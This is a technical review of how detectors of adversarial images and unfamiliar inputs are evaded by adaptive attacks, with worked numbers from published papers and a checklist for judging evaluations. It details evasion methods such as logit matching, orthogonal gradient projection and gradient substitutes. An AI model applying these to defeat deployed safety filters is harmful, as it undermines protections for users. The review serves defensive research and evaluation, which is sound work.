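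Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, point out that making an attack visible helps only if a person is looking at the input, and nobody looks at the raw laser readings in a self-driving car. They also note that Carlini and Wagner's results concern small changes, and argue that a detector should at least catch large ones, which no cleaning step can repair.

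Adam and colleagues' own detector compares the classifier with a second network trained differently. It rejects a digit if the two networks' probabilities for the classifier's chosen label differ by 0.4 or more. They tested it by attacking the classifier and detector together, using Carlini and Wagner's function G. The detector was right on 94% to 97% of images from two fast gradient attacks with a large budget, which fits their argument, although these attacks rarely fooled the classifier. Its accuracy was only 64% to 66% against Carlini and Wagner's attack on a classifier that also had noise-removing autoencoders between its layers.

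Adam and colleagues report that less than 7% of those images fooled the whole system. They get this figure by subtracting the detector's accuracy, 63.5%, from the share of images that fooled the classifier, 70.2%, which is not a valid calculation. If the detector missed about 35% of the 70% that fooled the classifier, roughly a quarter of the images got past both. The detector also rejected about 9% of clean digits.

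A better attack would probably have done more damage. When the attack also targeted the detector, its success rate against the classifier without autoencoders fell from 99% to 79%, and Adam and colleagues suspect that a weaker gradient caused the drop. This detector's score also depends on probabilities, so the attack may well have had the same scaling problem as Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector.

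### Attacks without access to the detector

The most common objection to these results is that real attackers seldom have the detector's parameters. Metzen and colleagues raised this reasonable objection about their own dynamic adversary, and Carlini and Wagner address it directly with their transfer tests.

For the extra-class detector, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half. The attacker trained a copy of the protected classifier on one half, and the defender trained the real one on the other. Images made against the copy fooled the real system 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.3. The same procedure against an unprotected classifier had the same success rate at a distance of 5.1, so the detector increased the distance by only 4%. With full access, the attacker needed a distance of just over 2, so almost all of the added protection came from hiding the classifier.

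The side network was separate from the classifier, so in this test the attacker could know the classifier but not the detector. The altered images still passed the defender's side network 84% of the time. When the attacker aimed for a more confident mistake, this rose to 98%, with 28% more distortion. Carlini and Wagner say this test used MNIST, but their other tests of the side network used CIFAR-10, so the setup isn't entirely clear.

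Hiding the training images didn't protect the kernel density detector either. The attacker estimated the density from 5% of the training data and the defender used the other 95%, yet the attack worked at the same distance as before.

The dropout detector did best, and it is the only one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner don't consider completely broken. An attacker has to find an image that works whichever units are off, and such images also tend to work on other networks. They transferred to other networks 90% of the time, or 98% with 15% more distortion. Full knowledge therefore gave the attacker little extra advantage, which Carlini and Wagner count as a success for the detector.

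MagNet, which rejects images its autoencoders can't rebuild and cleans the rest, was designed for an attacker who knows the classifier's parameters and knows that MagNet protects it, but doesn't know the autoencoders' parameters. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random. In *MagNet* (2017), Meng and Chen expected it to generalise well because its training uses no adversarial examples.

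Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked MagNet by training 32 autoencoders similar to the defender's. They searched for images that none of these autoencoders rejected and that fooled the classifier whichever autoencoder cleaned them. To leave a margin for error, they made their detectors stricter than MagNet's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%. The attack succeeded against the defender's MagNet on 99% of MNIST images and all CIFAR-10 images. Adding MagNet raised the average distance between the original and altered images from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. These distances are probably larger than necessary, because Carlini and Wagner hadn't tuned the attack.

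They also attacked APE-GAN, a similar guard that cleans images but rejects none, this time with full access. The attack made the cleaning step increase the changes to the images. Their average distance from the originals was 4.3 before cleaning and 5.8 after.

All these attackers knew what kind of detector they faced. A test by He, Wei and colleagues in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) suggests what happens when an attacker guesses the wrong kind. They made CIFAR-10 images that evaded one detector and measured the percentage that also evaded two others.

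| Attack designed against | Evades separate network | Evades side network | Evades kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network | 100 | 43 | 96 |
| Side network | 51 | 100 | 92 |
| Kernel density | 21 | 18 | 100 |

The high figures for kernel density mean little, since it had already failed on CIFAR-10 against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. In the other two columns, attackers who prepared for the wrong one of the two trained networks still succeeded about half the time, while those who prepared for kernel density succeeded much less often. So hiding the type of detector seems to give some protection, at least if the attacker gets only one try. Hiding only its parameters gave very little protection in most of these tests.

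### Combining several weak detectors

Combining several detectors didn't prevent the attack, even though an image that evades one detector often fails to evade another. When He and colleagues combined the three detectors in the table, they rejected an image if any of them raised an alarm. They then attacked the whole system by putting the highest of the three scores into Carlini and Wagner's function G, which let them optimise against all three detectors together. The attack succeeded. The average distance rose 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18, but the new distance was still less than one step out of 255 per colour value.

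Feature squeezing is a better candidate because its parts are meant to compensate for each other's weaknesses. Rounding colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The table gives the average distances He and colleagues needed. They used 1-bit colour for MNIST and 3-bit colour for CIFAR-10, with smoothing over 2 × 2 pixels.

| Guard | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
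|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothing only | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector using both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Rounding is hard to attack because a tiny change to an image usually leaves the rounded copy unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow. He et al. followed only the gradients for the original and smoothed copies, and kept any image along the way that passed the full test, including the rounded copy. With several random starts, this worked for every image they tried.

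On CIFAR-10 the combination looks easier to beat than rounding alone, which is doubtful. An image that passes the combined test gets similar probabilities before and after rounding, so it should usually fool the rounded classifier too. Most likely, the search against rounding alone was poor and 0.945 overstates the distance an attacker needs. The altered images also had an average suspicion score of 0.168, below the 0.225 of the unaltered photographs.

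Feature squeezing held up better on MNIST, where the attacker needed a distance of 4.76, more than three times the usual. He et al. call this "still very small", but Carlini and Wagner thought people might begin to notice a distance of 3.81. Feature squeezing therefore does force the attacker to change black-and-white digits more visibly, but few applications have images that simple.

He and colleagues also broke a larger ensemble on MNIST, in which a general classifier and a set of specialists vote and the system rejects images on which they disagree too much. The attack made all the relevant networks agree on a randomly chosen wrong digit. It needed an average distance of 2.50, which they report is 81% more than for a single classifier. The ensemble itself probably adds less than that, because the single-classifier figure seems to come from an easier attack that succeeded with any wrong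 digit.

Changing the combination at random doesn't necessarily help either. Adam and colleagues placed autoencoders at three points in a small digit classifier and switched each on or off at random, giving eight possible arrangements. Images made against the unprotected classifier fooled this system 14.0% of the time. When the attack ran against the changing system, it succeeded 98.4% of the time, because its many steps covered all eight arrangements. They believe that a network with 25 or more layers would have too many arrangements for this attack to work, but they didn't test one.

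### Copying the scores of a clean image

The share of researchers who tried adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, including several detectors, and got around every one, at least partly.

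One of them, by Roth and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and measures how much the predicted class loses of its lead. For a predicted class y and another class i, the score is

[ z_y(x) − zᵢ(x) ] − average of [ z_y(x + δ) − zᵢ(x + δ) ]

where z is a logit and δ is the noise. Suppose a clean image has a lead of 6 that falls to 5 under noise, for a score of 1. An attack that pushes for high confidence might produce a lead of 20 that falls to 8, for a score of 12. An attack that stops at the class border might produce a lead of 0.5 that falls to −4, for a score of 4.5. Both look suspicious, for opposite reasons.

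The way around this is to aim for ordinary confidence. Tramèr and colleagues took a clean image x_t from another class and altered x until its logits matched:

minimise ‖ z(x′) − z(x_t) ‖²

Roth and colleagues claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Against the matching attack, their detector caught 17% of altered images, and a more elaborate version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When the attack also averaged over the noise while matching, the classifier got every altered image wrong and the detection rate fell to zero, below the false-alarm rate on clean images.

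The same method works further inside the network. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a classifier that takes features from a pretrained network and rejects images with unusual class probabilities. They altered images so that their features matched those of a clean CIFAR-10 image from another class, which fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. If two images have the same features, any detector that uses only those features must give both the same result. In practice the match is only approximate, and it is harder to achieve on adversarially trained classifiers, so the attack may not work everywhere.

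Hu and colleagues built a detector that applies two tests. It rejects an image if adding noise changes the classifier's output too much, which catches images near a class border. It also rejects an image if a further attack would need too many steps to change the label, which catches images pushed far from the border. They intended the two tests together to catch every adversarial image.

A simple search finds such images. Tramèr and colleagues first made a very confident adversarial image, then searched along the straight line between it and the original. They moved away from the class border if a point was too sensitive to noise, and closer if it was too far from the border. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10, with no detections, and to less than 1% on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues had tested their own adaptive attack, but it summed four losses, and Tramèr and colleagues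 doubted that any search could lower all four at once.

### How long a retrained detector holds out

None of these attacks shows how well a detector trained against adaptive attacks, like Metzen and colleagues' second version, would work. Carlini and Wagner describe training their copy of the side network on adversarial examples prepared in advance, so their attack doesn't test the retrained one. The retrained detector's accuracy of more than 70% may also overstate its protection, because Metzen and colleagues measured it separately for each value of σ. A real attacker could try every value on the same image and keep whichever result got through.

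The closest thing to a test comes from Tramèr and colleagues' study of thirteen defences, one of which is by Yin and colleagues. Yin and colleagues train one detector for each class and attack the detectors during training. The detector for "cat" learns to accept images of cats and reject images of other classes, even those an attacker has altered to fool it. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks the label and the detector for that label decides whether to accept the image. In the other, the detector with the highest score does both.

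Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to survive, but then noticed a flaw in the attack that Yin and colleagues had used to test it. After fooling the classifier, that attack was designed to raise the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. But an image that the classifier labels "dog" only has to pass the dog detector, so any effort to raise the cat detector's score is wasted. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn and kept the best result.

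At a false-alarm rate of 5% and a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11% for the version with a separate classifier, and from 55% to 37% for the version in which the detectors choose the label. Doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered the figures by only one more point, so Tramèr and colleagues think these figures are close to the true values.

Retraining does help, since these detectors kept some robustness at a budget eight times as large as the one Metzen and colleagues used, while the detectors based on noise kept none. But 37% is lower than adversarial training achieves with the classifier alone, which Tramèr and colleagues put at over 40% for a network of moderate size. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) also names adversarial training as one of the few defences to keep any advantage under adaptive attacks.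 These figures suggest that this kind of training is better used on the classifier than on detectors. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the detectors might improve if the one for the true class were also trained on altered images, but they didn't try this.

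## Attacks that target detectors of unfamiliar data

Scores such as softmax confidence and energy respond to small changes in the input, so an attacker can follow their gradients just as easily as the classifier's. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, describe two ways to exploit this against a traffic sign classifier. An attacker can slightly alter a picture of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it and the classifier then labels it a stop sign. The attacker can also alter a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it and the system never acts on it. Rusert's attack likewise made text detectors reject good inputs, in this case by adding words.

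Chen and colleagues define the detector's error as the average of two probabilities:

error = ½ [ P(some allowed change makes the detector reject a familiar input) + P(some allowed change makes it accept an unfamiliar one) ]

An attack can only give a lower bound on this error, because a stronger attack might cause more. Ruling that out requires a certified detector, which comes with a proof that covers every allowed change to the input.

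The definition also assumes that a small change doesn't alter what an image shows. A photograph of a cat therefore still counts as familiar after an attack, even if the classifier now labels it a dog. Some people who test these detectors don't accept this assumption.

### Why attacking the classifier doesn't test the detector

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat the logits 6, 1 and 1 for cat, dog and ship. An attack on the classifier might change them to 1, 6 and 1. This makes the label wrong but leaves the top probability at 98.7% and the energy unchanged. A detector that uses either score accepts the photograph before and after the attack, so testing it with such attacks would make it look stable.

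Someone attacking the detector would aim for logits more like 2, 1.9 and 1.9. The label is still right, but its probability is only 36%, so the detector rejects a photograph it should accept. The usual attack on a classifier has no clear goal with unfamiliar images, because it moves an image away from its correct label and none of the classifier's labels is correct for these images.

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) found this weakness in earlier work on robust detection. One example is Open-Set Adversarial Defense, which combines adversarial training with extra denoising layers. Its designers had tested the detector by attacking the classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detection score itself, the scores of both familiar and unfamiliar images shifted drastically.

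### Starting from an unfamiliar image

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, let the attacker start from any image x, however unrelated to the classifier's task. The attacker chooses a class T and looks for an altered image x′ such that

C(x′) = T and distance(x, x′) < ε

while also pushing for high confidence. In one illustration, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a group of unfamiliar images various labels, with an average confidence of 53%. After the attack, it labelled them all "cat" with an average confidence of 100% (rounded).

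An attack that makes a classifier highly confident also works against a detector that flags low-confidence inputs. Sehwag and colleagues tested ODIN and a method that trains the classifier to give low confidence to artificial unfamiliar images. These detectors caught close to 85% of unaltered unfamiliar images but missed 99.8% of altered ones in the worst case across several classifiers and sources of unfamiliar images.

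Defenses designed for adversarial examples didn't help much. Feature squeezing and MagNet missed nearly all of the altered unfamiliar images. Against classifiers with adversarial training or a related provable method, the attack produced the attacker's chosen class up to four times as often from unfamiliar images as from familiar ones, probably because such training makes the classifier stable only around familiar images. An attacker who can submit any image can start from an unfamiliar one.

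### Attacking in both directions

For detectors that use class probabilities, Chen and colleagues run projected gradient descent with a different goal for each kind of image:

- For a familiar image, the attack minimises −(1/K) Σ log pᵢ, where K is the number of classes. This is smallest when all classes have the same probability, so the image looks unfamiliar.
- For an unfamiliar image, it minimises the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. This is smallest when one class has all the probability, so the image looks familiar.

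The attack on the Mahalanobis detector targets the output of the detector's logistic regression to make familiar images look unfamiliar and vice versa. It leaves out the small change that the full detector makes to each input before scoring, so an attack that included this step might work better.

An attack with ten steps and a perturbation budget of 1/255 was enough to defeat softmax, ODIN, the Mahalanobis score and outlier exposure. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, outlier exposure, which trains only on unaltered images, accepted a share of unfamiliar images up to 95.5 percentage points higher under attack.

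Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider a budget of 1/255 too small, since people still see the same picture at 8/255. They attacked the familiar images alone, the unfamiliar images alone, and both together. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, almost all earlier methods did worse than random guessing, including some trained to resist attacks.

*Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for all three conditions. The classifier is CLIP, with some classes of each dataset held out as unfamiliar. One detector rejects images whose class probabilities have high entropy. Another, MixDiff, blends the input image with other images, blends familiar images of the predicted class in the same way, and checks whether the classifier is more uncertain about the blended input. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

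| Altered images | Entropy, CIFAR-10 | Entropy, CIFAR-100 | MixDiff alone, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.88 | 79.87 | 88.16 |
| Familiar only | 47.42 | 36.86 | 61.00 |
| Unfamiliar only | 13.77 | 14.38 | 40.28 |
| Both | 2.68 | 2.21 | 20.45 |

MixDiff's score drops less than entropy's but still falls far below 50% when the attack alters both sets. Lee, Byun and colleagues describe the attack as changing the classifier's confidence, so it seems to target entropy rather than MixDiff's comparison. An attack on that comparison could lower the scores in the last column further.

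### What an AUROC far below 50% means

At an AUROC of 2.68%, the score still separates familiar from unfamiliar images well, but in the wrong direction. A randomly drawn familiar image is rated more suspicious than a randomly drawn unfamiliar one about 97% of the time.

Reversing the detector's scores would raise its AUROC on these altered images to 97.32% but would not be a defence. On unaltered images, the reversed detector's AUROC would be only 10.12%, and an attacker who learned of the reversal could push the scores the other way. The original detector's AUROC of 2.68% on the altered images is far enough below 50% to show that the attacker can control the score, which is worse than adding noise to it.

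A simple example shows why altering both sets does much more damage than altering one. Suppose suspicion scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar images and on 2 for unfamiliar ones. The AUROC is then 92.1%. If an attacker can move any score by 3, lowering the unfamiliar scores moves their centre to −1 and reduces the AUROC to 24.0%. Also raising the familiar scores moves their centre to 3, which is 4 above the unfamiliar centre, and the AUROC falls to 0.2%.

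But few real attackers could alter every input a system receives. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter controls only that picture, so the "unfamiliar only" row is closer to what a real attacker could do. The "both" row is useful as a worst case, but it doesn't predict how often a deployed detector would fail.

### Training against altered outliers

Chen and colleagues' repair, called ALOE, is a form of outlier exposure that also attacks the images during training. For a familiar image x_in with label y and an unrelated image x_out, the loss is

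max over δ of [ −log p_y(x_in + δ) ] + λ · max over δ of [ −(1/K) Σ log pᵢ(x_out + δ) ]

Here δ is any change within the budget and λ is the weight given to the unrelated images. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second trains the classifier to keep its confidence low on an unrelated image, even under the change that raises that confidence the most.

Chen and colleagues also tried training on altered familiar images alone, and on altered familiar images with unaltered outliers, but both did worse than ALOE. ALOE raised the AUROC under attack by up to 58.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 46.6 points on CIFAR-100, with almost no loss of classification accuracy on clean images.

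This test was adaptive, because the attacks had full access to the retrained network and targeted its detection score. Its weakness was that the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 1/255. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues raised this limit to 8/255, ALOE's scores changed so much that they no longer considered it robust. They also argue that ALOE works only if the outliers used in training resemble the unfamiliar images it later receives.

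Their own detector, the Adversarially Trained Discriminator (ATD), is designed to cover more kinds of unfamiliar data. It passes features from an adversarially trained classifier to a separate network, the discriminator, which learns to tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs. A generator supplies extra training examples by producing features that the discriminator misclassifies as familiar. Training also uses real familiar images and real outliers, and attacks both. It does not attack the generated features, which already work much like attacks.

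ATD had a much higher AUROC under attack than the earlier methods. This test was also adaptive, since Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran projected gradient descent through the whole detector, with budgets up to 8/255. But they trained and tested ATD with the same standard attack, so a different attack might find changes that theirs missed.

A two-dimensional example in the same paper shows that training a detector to resist attacks on familiar data can weaken its protection against attacks on unfamiliar data, and vice versa. Attacking the familiar points during training widened the region that the detector accepted, so those points stayed inside it after small changes. Attacking the unfamiliar points narrowed the accepted region in places where familiar and unfamiliar points were close together.

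### Smoothing the score with random noise

ALOE retrains the classifier, so it doesn't suit a finished one. ROSS, introduced by Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, leaves the classifier unchanged. It makes 25 copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and computes an existing detection score for each copy, where a high score means the image looks familiar. It then computes the median of the 25 scores, M, and their spread, D, which is the median distance of the scores from M.

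The median helps because one extreme score hardly affects it. To move it far, an attacker has to change the scores of about half the noisy copies. The spread provides a second clue, since Stoica and colleagues expect scores for unfamiliar images to vary more under noise. They combine the two as

S = min(m, M) + max(0, M − m) · (1 + λ/D)

where m is the value that 95% of familiar images exceed and λ is 0.05. Suppose m is 2. An image with a median of 5 and a spread of 0.1 gets a score of 2 + 3 × 1.5 = 6.5. If the spread is 0.5, the score is 5.3. An image with a median of 1.5 keeps that score however small its spread, because some very unfamiliar images have scores that are low but stable.

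The table gives the AUROC in percent at a budget of 8/255, averaged over several unfamiliar datasets. The fDBD score was among the steadier detectors in the comparisons by Krumpl and colleagues.

| Score | CIFAR-10, familiar altered | CIFAR-10, unfamiliar altered | CIFAR-100, familiar altered | CIFAR-100, unfamiliar altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 27.9 | 3.8 | 18.5 | 5.7 |
| Softmax with ROSS | 52.3 | 52.7 | 38.0 | 37.5 |
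| fDBD | 35.5 | 17.9 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| fDBD with ROSS | 59.1 | 58.8 | 42.6 | 44.7 |

ROSS protects about equally in both directions. At this budget, however, it only raises detection on CIFAR-10 from far below random guessing to slightly above it, and detection on CIFAR-100 doesn't reach that level. ROSS is more useful against smaller changes. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, fDBD with ROSS had an AUROC of 81% in both directions, compared with 76% and 70% without it.

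The noise also makes detection worse when there is no attack. With GEN, a score that generalises entropy, the AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-10 data was 91.2% at the lowest noise level tested and 84.7% at the level used in the main tests. A system that mostly encounters accidental errors would lose more from the noise than it gained, though Stoica and colleagues call the drop a minimal sacrifice.

The main tests used non-adaptive attacks, which followed the gradient of the original score, such as softmax, and did not account for the noise, the median or the spread. Stoica and colleagues also tested ROSS with an adaptive attack that averages gradients over random noise. It was weaker than the plain attack, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher at a budget of 4/255 with five noisy copies. They take this as a sign that the main results are not too optimistic, since they expect the original score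 to give a more precise gradient. But the best possible attack on ROSS must be at least as strong as the plain one, so their adaptive attack evidently missed some of the most harmful changes.

### Combining three signals

Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, combine three scores from an unchanged classifier, on the reasoning that an attack which leaves one score looking normal may disturb another. Their first score is the energy, computed after subtracting each class's average logit on familiar images. Their second estimates how far the classifier's features would have to move before the top class lost its lead:

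distance = lead / size of the lead's gradient

The lead is the gap between the largest logit and the average of the next four. A lead of 4 with a gradient of size 2 gives a distance of 2, while the same lead with a gradient of size 8 gives 0.5, so the second decision is more fragile. The third score measures how much flipping or slightly cropping the image changes the class probabilities.

TriScore puts the three scores on a common scale, using only familiar images, and gives more weight to any score that is unusually high for the current input. If the fragility score is 3 standard deviations above normal and the other two are close to normal, fragility gets nearly all the weight. In a plain average, the two normal scores would dilute the high one.

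Gursoy and Mansard tested TriScore on four ImageNet classifiers, using ten kinds of attack. It had the highest average AUROC of 16 detectors on every classifier, between 62.1% and 72.0%, but it led the next best by only 0.5 to 1.7 points. To catch 95% of the altered images, it would have to reject 71% to 89% of clean ones, far too many for almost any system.

Unlike Chen and colleagues' tests, these tests required TriScore to reject ImageNet photographs that attacks had altered to make the classifier mislabel them. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the same photographs are still familiar and the detector should accept them. A detector that ignored small changes completely, as their definition requires, would score about 50% in TriScore's test. Rejecting the altered photographs suits a system that only needs to avoid wrong labels, but not one that looks for new classes.

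Part of TriScore's advantage comes from using several scores. When Gursoy and Mansard combined three existing detectors (GEN, nearest neighbours and softmax), the average AUROC was 66.8%, compared with TriScore's 65.8%. But TriScore's lowest AUROC on any classifier was higher than that combination's lowest, and TriScore doesn't have to store and search features from the training images.

Gursoy and Mansard call their test non-adaptive because the attacks targeted only the classifier. They state that TriScore is not robust against an attacker who takes the detector into account. The images they made to evade TriScore often also evaded energy, softmax and other standard scores that the attack had not targeted. As a possible defence, they suggest weighting the three scores in a random or non-differentiable way, so that an attacker has no clean gradient to follow. The colour rounding in feature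 squeezing also removed the gradient, but it didn't stop He and colleagues' attack.

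## How to tell whether an adaptive test was strong enough

Stoica and colleagues' adaptive attack on their detector ROSS did less damage than the plain attack, which shows that the adaptive attack's search was poor. But in most cases, a failed adaptive attack could mean either a good detector or a poor attack, and robust accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

### Four ways an attack can fail

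Some guards, such as the colour rounding in feature squeezing, give the attacker no useful gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attack such guards using backward-pass differentiable approximation. The attack runs the real guard, but uses a smooth substitute for the rounding or similar step when computing the gradient. For rounding, the substitute can leave the value unchanged, since the rounded image is close to the original. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but usually still useful.

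A guard that adds random noise gives a different gradient every time, so an attack that uses one draw per step may keep changing direction. Following the average gradient over many draws fixes this. If the noise in one pixel's gradient is three times as large as the useful part, a single draw gives the wrong sign about 37% of the time, and an average of 100 draws gives it less than 0.1% of the time.

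Badly scaled losses can also make an attack fail. Most attacks on a detector add a loss for the classifier to a loss for the detector. If the detector's gradient is 100 times as large as the classifier's, it almost always determines the direction of the step, and the attack evades the detector without ever fooling the classifier. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector had this kind of scaling problem. Using logits instead of probabilities helps, and so does trying several weights for the two losses.

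Even when losses are well scaled, their gradients can point in conflicting directions. The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If two gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.76, a step along their sum makes only 35% as much progress on each goal as a step of the same length aimed at that goal alone. The classifier's loss can also keep rising after the label has flipped, so the attack may keep optimizing for a goal it has already reached.

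### Pursuing one goal at a time

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) designed *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* around this last problem. Let g_C be the direction that most raises the classifier's loss and g_D the direction that most lowers the detector's suspicion. While the classifier still gives the right label, the attack follows

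g_C − [ (g_C · g_D) / ‖g_D‖² ] g_D

This removes the part of g_C that lies along g_D, so a small step toward a wrong label leaves the detector's score roughly unchanged. Once the label is wrong, the attack swaps the two gradients' roles and lowers that score without correcting the label. With the earlier cosine of −0.76, each step makes 65% of the progress that an unprojected step would make toward its current goal, while barely affecting the other goal. The attacker also doesn't have to choose a weight.

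Bryniarski and colleagues used the attack on four published detectors: Trapdoor, DLA, SID and SPAM. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) lists the results next to those of its own detector. At a budget of 8/255 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, all four had a robust accuracy of 0%. Even at a false-alarm rate of 50%, the best, SPAM, reached only 38%. At a smaller budget of 0.01 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, DLA kept a robust accuracy of 62.6%, so a test at that budget alone would have made it look fairly robust.

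### Checks a reader can make

Carlini and Wagner ended their study of ten detectors with advice for people who propose new ones. They recommend testing against a strong attack, showing that an attacker with full knowledge fails, reporting false alarms as well as detections, using more than MNIST, and releasing the code. A reader can then check whether the attack itself worked properly:

- Robust accuracy should fall to about zero as the budget grows. With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with a clean one from another class that the guard accepts.
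- More steps and more random starts should barely change the result. A long attack should also do at least as much damage as a one-step attack.
- The test should try several loss weights, and the most damaging one should not be the largest or smallest. Otherwise a weight outside the range might do better.
- Gradients should not be zero or tiny for many inputs. An attack that uses no gradients, and instead queries both the classifier and the detector, should not beat the gradient attack.
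- The same attack should defeat a guard that is already known to be weak.
- An altered image should count as a success only if it fools the classifier and passes the guard at the same time.
- Every robustness figure should come with its false-alarm rate, and preferably with the system's accuracy on clean images.

These checks can expose a weak attack but can't prove that an attack is strong. Another check uses Tramèr's link between detection and classification to turn a claim about a detector into a claim about a classifier that readers can judge for plausibility.

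### A detector that compares layers

The detector of Yun and colleagues is a good one to check because its evaluation is more thorough than most. The detector is based on how an attack spreads through a network. Yun and colleagues compared clean images with altered copies and measured how much the difference grew from one layer to the next. Across 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, 88% of attacked copies had at least one unusually large jump in this difference, compared with 4% of copies with harmless changes such as cropping or noise.

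A system in use has no clean original to compare with, so the detector relies on two indirect scores. For the first, small networks trained on clean images try to reconstruct the values in earlier layers from those in the last hidden layer. If eₖ is the squared error at layer k and there are n such layers, the score is

RT(x) = [ log n − H ] · log( average of the eₖ )

H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax. The first factor is large when a few layers have most of the error and zero when all the errors are equal, regardless of their size. An attacker can therefore lower a high score either by shrinking the errors or by evening them out. To compute the second score, LT, the detector applies small learned transformations to the image and checks whether the class probabilities change more than would be expected from the inner values. It then ranks each score against those of clean images,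 converts the ranks to values on a standard bell curve, squares these values and adds them to get RLT.

Against an ordinary fixed attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, RLT caught 99.3% of altered images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The adaptive attack instead minimises

−L(x + δ, y) + λ · RLT(x + δ)

Here L is the classifier's loss, δ the change to the image and λ the weight on evading the detector. Robust accuracy fell to between 20.7% and 23.4%, depending on λ. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that this attack substantially stresses the detector.

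The attack handles the ranking step's missing gradient by using a smooth substitute. The ranking step is flat between neighbouring clean scores and beyond the highest one. With 5,000 clean images, every score beyond the highest becomes the same value, about 3.7, so the exact gradient is zero where a heavily altered image is likely to start.

The choice of weights is less reassuring, because the largest of the three tried did the most damage at every false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, robust accuracy was 74.8% with λ = 0.25, 73.0% with λ = 0.5 and 68.5% with λ = 1. A weight of 2 or 5 might lower it further. The attack took 50 steps. The adaptive tests used budgets no larger than 8/255, so they don't show whether accuracy falls to zero at larger ones.

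Yun and colleagues also ran the orthogonal attack, so we can compare two attacks on the same detector. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at a false-alarm rate of 50%, when each attack targets the score the detector uses.

| Score in use | Weighted sum, λ = 1 | Orthogonal attack |
|---|---|---|
| RT alone | 75.6 | 56.2 |
| LT alone | 46.5 | 55.3 |
| RLT | 68.5 | 80.8 |

Neither attack is consistently stronger. The weighted sum understated the damage to RT alone by at least 19 points, and the orthogonal attack understated the damage to RLT by at least 12. The two attacks also lead to different conclusions about whether adding LT to RT helps. An attacker could run both and keep whichever image succeeded, so the true robust accuracy of RLT is probably lower than the figure from either attack.

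The weighted sum may struggle with RT because its two goals, causing a mistake and lowering RT, come into conflict during the attack. On clean images, the gradients for the two goals had a median cosine of −0.03, so the goals hardly conflict at the start. On images that already fooled the classifier, the median was −0.76, and a weighted sum works badly when the gradients oppose each other this strongly. Yun and colleagues take the −0.76 as evidence that the attacker faces a strong trade-off, but an attacker whose image is already mislabelled no longer needs to raise the classifier's loss.

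Yun and colleagues checked for hidden gradients with SimBA, an attack that needs no gradients, using 1,000 queries per image. SimBA lowered the unprotected classifier's accuracy to 5.5%, while the protected system kept 97.6% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. But SimBA queried only the classifier and never the detector's score, so this fixed attack doesn't show whether a gradient-free search would find images that evade RLT. They list stronger attacks on the detector, restarts and query attacks as future work.

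### How false alarms can inflate robust accuracy

In these adaptive tests, system robust accuracy has a specific definition:

1 − P(wrong label and accepted | correct label before the attack)

Only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack count, and rejecting the clean version of an image does not lower the score. A detector that rejected everything would therefore score 100%, but it would score 0% on robust accuracy with detection, the stricter measure that Tramèr uses.

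Comparing the reported figures with those for random rejection shows the effect clearly. If an attack makes the classifier mislabel every image, as the ordinary fixed attack did here, a guard that rejects half of all inputs at random still counts as defending 50% of them. The table uses the results for λ = 1, in percent.

| False-alarm rate | Reported robust accuracy | Random rejection | Clean images accepted and labelled correctly | Possible robust accuracy with detection |
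|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.7 | 5 | 88.7 | 15–19 |
| 10 | 26.0 | 10 | 84.7 | 16–24 |
| 25 | 44.5 | 25 | 71.7 | 20–41 |
| 50 | 68.5 | 50 | 48.7 | 20–49 |

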